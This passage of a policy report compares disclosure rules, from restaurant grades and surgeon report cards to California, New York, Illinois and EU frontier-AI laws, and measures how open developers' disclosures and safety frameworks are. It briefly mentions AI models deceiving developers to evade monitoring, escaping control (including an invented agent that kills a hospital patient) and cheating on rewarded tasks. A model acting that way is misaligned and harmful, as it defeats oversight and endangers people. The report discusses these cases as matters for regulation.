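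Unravelling is also incomplete in practice. Maricopa County in Arizona adopted voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, as the theory predicts, but the best A-grade restaurants also posted less often than weaker ones. The researchers' preferred explanation is that the best restaurants withheld their grades to show confidence. Customers who assumed that a missing grade meant poor hygiene would therefore have misjudged some of the cleanest restaurants.

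### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The most influential evidence for mandatory disclosure comes from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and inspectors began issuing grade cards in January 1998. Cities in the county could decide whether to require restaurants to display the cards, and most required it by the end of the year.

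Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, examined inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, and hospital admissions across California. They found that hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent.

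The hospital result mattered most, because higher scores alone could have meant that inspectors had become more lenient. It also had a large effect on policy. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades, and in 61 percent of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness. Fung and colleagues used the Los Angeles cards as their model of good disclosure.

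Ho and colleagues initially accepted the finding too. While planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions varied too much for them to reliably detect even a 20 percent effect. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, they reexamined the Los Angeles case using hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and decades of reported illnesses.

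Ho and colleagues found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the restaurant grade cards appeared. Its main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Cases were already falling by 1996 and kept falling in counties that did not change their restaurant grading. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles but by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. The researchers also applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998, and it produced an equally large effect.

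The original model also assumed that food-borne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but they did not. When Ho and colleagues removed this assumption and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the effect of the cards disappeared.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion. They confirmed that illness fell sharply in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties as well. This is possible, but contaminated eggs are a simpler explanation, because it would be strange for the cards to have a larger effect in Orange County than in Los Angeles, which introduced them.

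Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners read the cards and acted on them. It is less clear that kitchens became cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project, founded by Fung, Graham and Weil, reports some evidence that Los Angeles inspectors grew more lenient. It also reports grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

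A later experiment in San Francisco offers some support for the last link in the chain. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent, relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive a second.

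### Surgeons' report cards and the avoidance of hard cases

Companies can also respond to disclosure by improving the published number instead of the thing it measures. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient could see risks that the adjustment missed.

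In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere, using data on about 1.77 million elderly Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. They chose these patients because a hospital has little control over who arrives with a heart attack, whereas a surgeon can decline to operate.

After the report cards were introduced, a patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13 percent. All of the increase went to healthier patients. Among patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent, and repeat heart attacks also increased. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of cardiac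 surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point among patients who had the operation, which looks like a success, but Dranove and colleagues attribute the drop to surgeons choosing healthier patients. One benefit of the report cards was that teaching hospitals took on a larger share of the severe cases. Overall, the policy did more harm than good during the period studied, which was at most the first four years, though surgeons may have improved their skills later.

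Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation, because hospitals would then gain less by turning people away. AI companies could similarly influence what gets reported. If a rule covers only released models, a company can keep its most dangerous model for internal use and publish reassuring reports on the others. If the company chooses its own tests, it can avoid the ones its model might fail. A better rule would cover every model above a threshold and fix at least some of the tests in advance.

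### Who would act on information about AI

*Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Frontier AI has several possible audiences with different powers.

Under a pure disclosure rule, regulators can hire experts and demand clarification, but they would need a new law to stop a dangerous model.

Customers can act sooner by choosing another supplier. They will switch if a model leaks their data or ruins their code, but they have less reason to do so over a risk that falls mainly on other people. Unlike a diner who risks food poisoning by ignoring a restaurant's C hygiene grade, a company that buys a cheap model with weak protection against bioweapon misuse is unlikely to be the victim.

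Insurers could correct some of this by charging reckless developers higher premiums, if the developers are liable for the harm and need insurance. Courts can make a company pay damages after an injury and force it to hand over internal documents, as the tobacco companies eventually had to. A published safety framework helps plaintiffs compare the company's promises with its conduct. Neither liability nor insurance works well for a disaster so large that the developer could never pay for it.

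An AI company's employees understand its systems best and can protest, resign or report violations. Disclosure helps them most when it includes a public commitment they can hold their employer to. But their employer still faces the competitive pressure that *Pacing the Frontier* described, and rivals also read the disclosures for their own purposes.

All of these readers lack the long record of outcomes that diners and heart patients have. Los Angeles inspected its roughly 20,000 restaurants about twice a year, and Dranove and colleagues could compare treatment with what happened to more than a million patients. Nobody can check whether a developer's safety score predicts catastrophes if there haven't been any.

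A record without catastrophes is only weak evidence that the risk of one is low. If a company had a constant 26 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten safe years would therefore be just enough to rule out an annual risk of 26 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, but not enough to rule out 20 percent. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because companies replace their models every few months and an old model's record may reveal little about a new one.

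Near misses happen more often than accidents, so reports of them give readers more to learn from. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, for example, helped persuade Amodei that the industry had to slow down. But if customers and regulators punish a company for every near miss it reports, the company has a reason to stop looking for them, which is the same difficulty that surgeons' report cards exposed.

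## What the laws require developers to publish and report

Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to publish their safety plans, describe the risks of each new model and report serious accidents. New York and Illinois will add similar duties on 1 January 2027, and the European Union gained the power to enforce its own requirements in August 2026. Most near misses fall outside the American definitions of a serious accident, so companies don't have to disclose them.

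Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law keeps the older bill's whistleblower protections and its requirement to publish a safety plan, but drops its annual audit and its ban on releasing dangerous models (GovBuddy, *SB 53*). New York's legislature also first passed a stronger bill, a version of the RAISE Act that would have let the attorney general block a model's release, according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An amending bill printed in January replaced that version with one close to California's law (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois then used most of the same wording in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but restored the annual audit (Illinois General Assembly).

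*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed while those that matched industry practice became law. SB 53 states that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The laws therefore mainly make existing disclosures compulsory, more uniform and harder to withdraw.

### Which companies the laws cover

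All three states define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25, which the same cluster would reach in about three days. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk" and applies its strictest rules to it.

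The states place most duties on "large" frontier developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and ignore these duties without owing a fine under that clause.

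New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at universities. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out that California's law has no such geographical limit, so it may reach companies elsewhere. The difference matters little for a model that anyone can use online.

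The compute threshold is more likely to cause trouble. Lawmakers could set it too high and miss dangerous models, or set it too low and burden fairly harmless ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) emphasizes the second problem. Over time, a fixed threshold can also become too high for some models and too low for others, because better methods let developers build a given capability with less computing power while the largest companies keep using more.

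SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check this. Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new statute, and can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below that threshold.

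### The safety framework

A large developer in California must publish a framework that covers ten topics, and New York and Illinois list the same ten. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Other topics include outside testing, the security of unreleased model weights, responses to incidents, and the danger that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

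The states do not approve the framework or set an acceptable level of risk. A company can choose a high threshold for danger and weak safeguards and still comply, as long as it describes them. But the laws also require the company to follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't.

Holding companies to their own promises also rewards vagueness. Suppose one company promises to "strengthen safeguards as appropriate" when a model becomes dangerous. Another promises to withhold any model that helps untrained volunteers complete a specified laboratory task until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work. A prosecutor could show that the second company had broken its promise, but would struggle to prove anything against the first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the frameworks of twelve companies,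 warned that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify.

California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York doesn't define "in detail", but the office in the state's Department of Financial Services that runs the programme can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. SB 53 gives no California agency comparable power over frameworks.

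*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, names the level of detail as one of the choices that will shape California's programme for years. It presents the law as an application of the California report's "trust but verify" approach, but the statute relies more on trust than on verification. Although the attorney general can sue, the law creates no right to inspect a company's systems and requires no outside audit.

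Requiring more detail could make the laws go out of date sooner. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. A state could still ask for more detail without dictating the tests. It could require every framework to name a test, the result that would cause concern and the action that would follow, and let the company choose all three. Readers could then at least tell whether the company had done what it said it would.

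Developers must review their frameworks every year. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The state laws do not prohibit changes that weaken the framework.

### The report that accompanies a new model

Developers must also publish a transparency report no later than the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must give the release date, intended uses, restrictions on use, supported languages and similar facts. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card that contains all of this information.

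This closes the gap Google left when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results. It doesn't guarantee informative results. The law requires summaries of the assessments the company carried out under its own framework, so a company that promises few tests will have little to report.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the report further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

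- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack therefore counts under the second item only if the model acts largely alone. If a human hacker closely directs a model that finds the flaws and writes the code, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. Many of the cyber risks that led Amodei to call for binding rules involve this kind of human-directed attack.

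These reports cover only models that a company makes available to others. For models it uses internally, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months.

EU rules require developers to report more to regulators than they publish. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks and secure them against theft. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes that the Act doesn't strictly require a safety framework. That requirement comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their full framework, along with a detailed report on each model by the time they release it, though the Code allows a short delay in some cases. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic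 risk.

### What counts as an incident

The three states use the same four categories of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

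California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

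The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone with them, the theft would not meet the first category. California's lawmakers evidently considered a wider definition, because the whistleblower chapter of SB 53 also counts thefts that lead to property damage. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody has been injured.

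The fourth category is the only one that covers near misses. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident did minor damage, so a state would have had a clear right to a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. A company does not have to report an accident that exposes a serious weakness without deception or injury. One reason to keep the categories narrow is that an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. Singer and colleagues say California has yet to settle how to sort incident information and needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

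In the initial report, all three states ask for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. None of the statutes requires the company to investigate the cause, although New York's office may consider asking for more information after an incident.

Each state exempts these reports from its public-records law, so the public sees only an annual summary with the companies' names removed. The summaries start in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. They can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers can't use them to avoid a careless developer.

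### Audits, registration and fines

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

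The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including whether it followed its own framework. The auditor does not evaluate the quality of the framework, so a company with a lax one could pass every year.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, identify their major owners and pay a share of the programme's costs. California does not require registration or audits, but both it and Illinois protect whistleblowers. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists whistleblower protection as one of the main differences between the California and New York laws. The protections in California and Illinois focus on employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees can report a serious danger even when the company has broken no law,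 and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel.

The table sets out the main requirements for large developers. The European column assumes that the developer has signed the Code of Practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
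| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Annual revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public | To AI Office |
| Risk report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release | To AI Office, normally by release |
| Change to framework | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 5 business days |
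| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold |
| Annual compliance audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

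GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws work as a single system and move American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. That is a fair description of what developers must publish and report, but regulators' powers are very different. The EU combines disclosure with restriction, since the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. The three states can punish a developer for hiding a danger or breaking its own rules, but these laws don't let them stop a release.

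### Disclosure about training

The documents described so far mostly cover what a model can do, how dangerous that is and what the company has done about it. They don't describe how the company made the model. Two other rules partly cover this, mainly to benefit people whose work or personal data companies use in training.

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system available to Californians, and again before each substantial modification. It has no compute or revenue threshold, and it covers systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must provide a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, roughly how much data the datasets contain, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. They must also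 disclose whether they bought or licensed any of the data, whether they cleaned it, and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data. AB 2013 contains no penalty clause of its own.

The EU requires a public summary of training content for nearly all general-purpose models, and the Commission has published a template for it. Developers name the large public datasets they used and the web domains they took the most content from. They also disclose whether they trained on licensed data, users' data or synthetic data. They give the total amount of data only in broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in that band could have been trained on almost 10,000 times as much text as another.

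Neither document reveals much about training methods, because neither rule makes a company publish how it divided its computing power or what behaviour it rewarded. Two companies that train on the same web pages and licensed books could publish much the same summary, even if one spends nearly all its computing power on pretraining and the other spends half of it rewarding the model for completing long programming tasks. The second model might be far better at hacking, and might have learned to cheat on tasks when cheating earned a reward.

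The EU AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation on their training methods, main design choices and computing power, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The three state laws on frontier models contain no equivalent duty.

### An invented developer under all four regimes

Suppose a California company called Corvane earns $2 billion a year and has signed the European Code. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it worldwide on 1 March 2028, when all the duties in the table apply. Suppose also that nobody has amended the laws.

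Corvane's first filings come long before the release, because it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations, which it would normally know when it plans the training run. It must also have current registrations in New York and Illinois. By 1 March it must publish its transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments. One system card can serve all three states if the summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires. Corvane also posts its training-data documentation for California and its training summary for the EU, and sends the AI Office its full model report. The public can read everything except the model report and any passages Corvane has redacted.

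On Monday 12 June, Corvane removes from its framework a promise that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks before release, and leaves the testing to its own staff. It must send the new version to the AI Office by 19 June, and publish it with a justification by 12 July to satisfy the three states. The public might not learn of the change for a month. The statutes don't specify which version binds Corvane in the meantime. If it released a model in late June without outside tests, an attorney general could argue that it had broken the framework still on its website.

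No state could make Corvane restore the promise. The Commission could find staff testing too weak to meet the Act's requirements and demand something better. The Illinois auditor would check whether Corvane had published the change on time, but wouldn't have to decide whether the change was wise.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 September, Corvane learns that one of its agents has escaped its control and shut down the computers of a hospital in Antwerp, and that a patient has died as a result. The state laws don't require an incident to happen in the state, so Corvane has to report this one in America as well as in Europe:

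- **By 9 a.m. on 12 September**, it alerts an appropriate authority, if the agent still poses an imminent danger to life.
- **By 13 September**, it reports to the AI Office, if the shutdown amounts to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Otherwise the death alone gives it until 21 September.
- **By 9 a.m. on 14 September**, it reports to New York's office in the Department of Financial Services, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
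- **By 26 September**, it reports to California's Office of Emergency Services.

The public would not see these reports. Journalists might learn about the death from the hospital, but the state filings would reach the public only in the anonymous summaries due in January 2029.

If Corvane reported nothing to any of the three states, and these were its first violations, it would face fines of at most $1 million in each, a total equal to about 13 hours of its revenue. The EU could fine it up to 3 percent of its turnover, or $60 million, about 11 days' revenue. A company that expected the news to cost it a $100 million contract would save money by staying silent, even if it were certain to pay every fine. The state penalties are probably large enough to make a company file routine documents on time, but not to make it disclose something seriously damaging. For that, the states depend on whistleblowers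 and on the company's fear of lawsuits and of a worse scandal if the truth comes out later.

### Federal preemption

As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides the three state laws. Congress could pass one, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

An early attempt to preempt state AI laws was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget law, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then. The centre argues that neither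 a president nor an agency can cancel a state's AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, though it can direct federal lawyers to sue.

Several proposals in 2026 would have had Congress adopt the states' approach and then preempt state laws. In June, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", which would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law and then preempt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its rules for frontier models closely tracked those of the three states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would preempt state laws for three years and quoted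 a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Supporters of preemption say that separate state laws burden companies. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, a response to Senator Maria Cantwell's federal framework, Londono (2026) wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This may be true of AI regulation in general, where states have passed laws on many subjects, but it is less convincing for frontier disclosure because the three laws share their thresholds and most of their wording. Corvane could use one framework and one system card everywhere, and could meet California's incident deadline by sending its 72-hour report there too. It would still need two registrations, one audit and some duplicate filings.

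California and New York can let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if it is at least roughly as strict, although companies would still have to send New York copies of their reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard is now possible. The effect on disclosure would depend on whether that standard set a minimum, as Amodei wants, or a maximum. A minimum would extend the basic duties to the whole country and still let Illinois require audits. A maximum modelled on SB 53 would end the Illinois audit requirement, possibly before any audits had begun.

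## How much developers have disclosed so far

Until recently, companies largely decided for themselves what to publish about their frontier models. Researchers have measured how much the companies revealed, how much they promised in their safety frameworks, and how openly they later changed those promises. Since California's SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework.

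### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest of these measurements. It has 100 indicators, each a specific thing a company could disclose, and a company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. In the third edition, which Wan and colleagues published in December 2025, 34 indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release.

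Seven of the 13 companies submitted reports on their own disclosures. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored every company separately on every indicator. They agreed on 89 percent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

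The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, ahead of Writer and AI21 Labs (66). All three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic came next with 46, followed by Google, Amazon (39), OpenAI, DeepSeek (32), Meta and Alibaba (26). Mistral came next, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Within these totals, scores differ widely by topic. The table gives the percentage of indicators that each of six companies satisfied on five topics, along with the average for all 13 companies.

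| | Obtaining data | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Google | 33% | 11% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Meta | 33% | 22% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 25% |

OpenAI and Anthropic met most of the indicators on risks and safeguards but none on computing power. For a reader who cares mainly about catastrophic risk, the scores on individual indicators are more useful than the totals, because a company gets as much credit for stating how much water its training consumed as for naming the outsiders who tested the model before release.

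Companies also reveal more about what their models can do than about the dangers. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues suggest one reason is that good capability results attract customers, while risk results can invite lawsuits.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence about frontier developers. IBM put the total cost of its Granite model at about $10 million, which is small by frontier standards, so its rivals had less to gain from reading about it. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclose the least about how much they used.

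Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, customers don't treat silence as a bad sign, and the chain of disclosures that economic theory predicts has stalled.

A point on the index shows only that a company has published something. A company that tested its model before release and reported the results would earn the point for risk evaluation even if the results were alarming or wrong. Midjourney's image model has the same score as xAI's chatbot, but that doesn't mean the two are equally dangerous.

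### The fall since 2024

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41, partly because the index changed. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the ones it deliberately trained for.

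The 2025 average includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which had not been scored before. Without these four, it would be about 49, so their addition accounts for roughly half of the drop.

Other signs of decline are firmer. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent. Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024 but did not do so again. One company declined, saying it did not see itself as an AI developer.

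The latest edition on the website, from December 2025, covers the companies' leading models as of May 2025, so it can't show whether the new laws have changed anything.

### What the safety frameworks promise

The index covers safety frameworks only briefly, although the new laws rely on them heavily. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the passages behind it and suggested an improvement.

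Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

The gap between the median and the best existing practice was widest in governance, which concerns who makes safety decisions and who checks them. The median company scored 20 percent, while a company that copied the best practices would score 75 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Companies could fix this without new science, because other industries have had auditors and risk officers for decades.

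Other gaps are harder to close. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Their frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any condition that an outsider could measure. Most companies scored near zero on plans to look for unidentified dangers. On the risk of losing control of a model, they typically described open research questions instead of safeguards.

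SaferAI graded the frameworks against an approach that some of the same researchers had proposed earlier. Readers who doubt that nuclear-style risk management suits AI will give the scores less weight. SaferAI also scored whether a commitment appears in the document, not its quality or whether the company keeps it. A careless company that copies its rivals' best paragraphs could therefore outscore a careful one that writes little down.

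### Changes that companies did not announce

Companies can also rewrite a framework after publishing it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from the company's own account of it, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu collected 43 versions of frameworks from the twelve companies that had published one, then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions from seven of those companies.

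A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Mere rewording doesn't count. Zhu sorted the material changes by how the company had described them:

- **Announced.** Meta's rule for a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta quoted both versions in its changelog.
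- **Partly announced.** Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions could become less frequent.
- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its model releases. It reduced this to a clause on outside evaluation that it could apply at its discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

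The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not:

strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose Corvane, the invented company from the previous section, makes ten material changes. It clearly announces four of them. Another three weaken security commitments, but Corvane's changelog describes them only as "updated security provisions". The changelog omits the last three, which affect how Corvane monitors the models it uses internally. The strict rate is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60 percent, and the lenient rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percent.

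The result depends on how finely the researcher divides the text. Counting the three monitoring changes as one would give Corvane eight changes and lower the rates to 50 percent and 12.5 percent.

Zhu could calculate the rate for eight revisions. The other four were by xAI, which published no account of its changes.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
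| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Grouping the changes by section of the document, as in the second Corvane calculation, lowers the overall rates to 49 percent and 20 percent.

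Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and explained in detail why it had dropped its promise to pause on its own. But it omitted 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic often publishes a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, but did not publish one for version 3.0. It published one for version 3.1 that showed all five material changes, but the accompanying written summaries fully identified only three of them.

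### Were the changes mostly weakenings?

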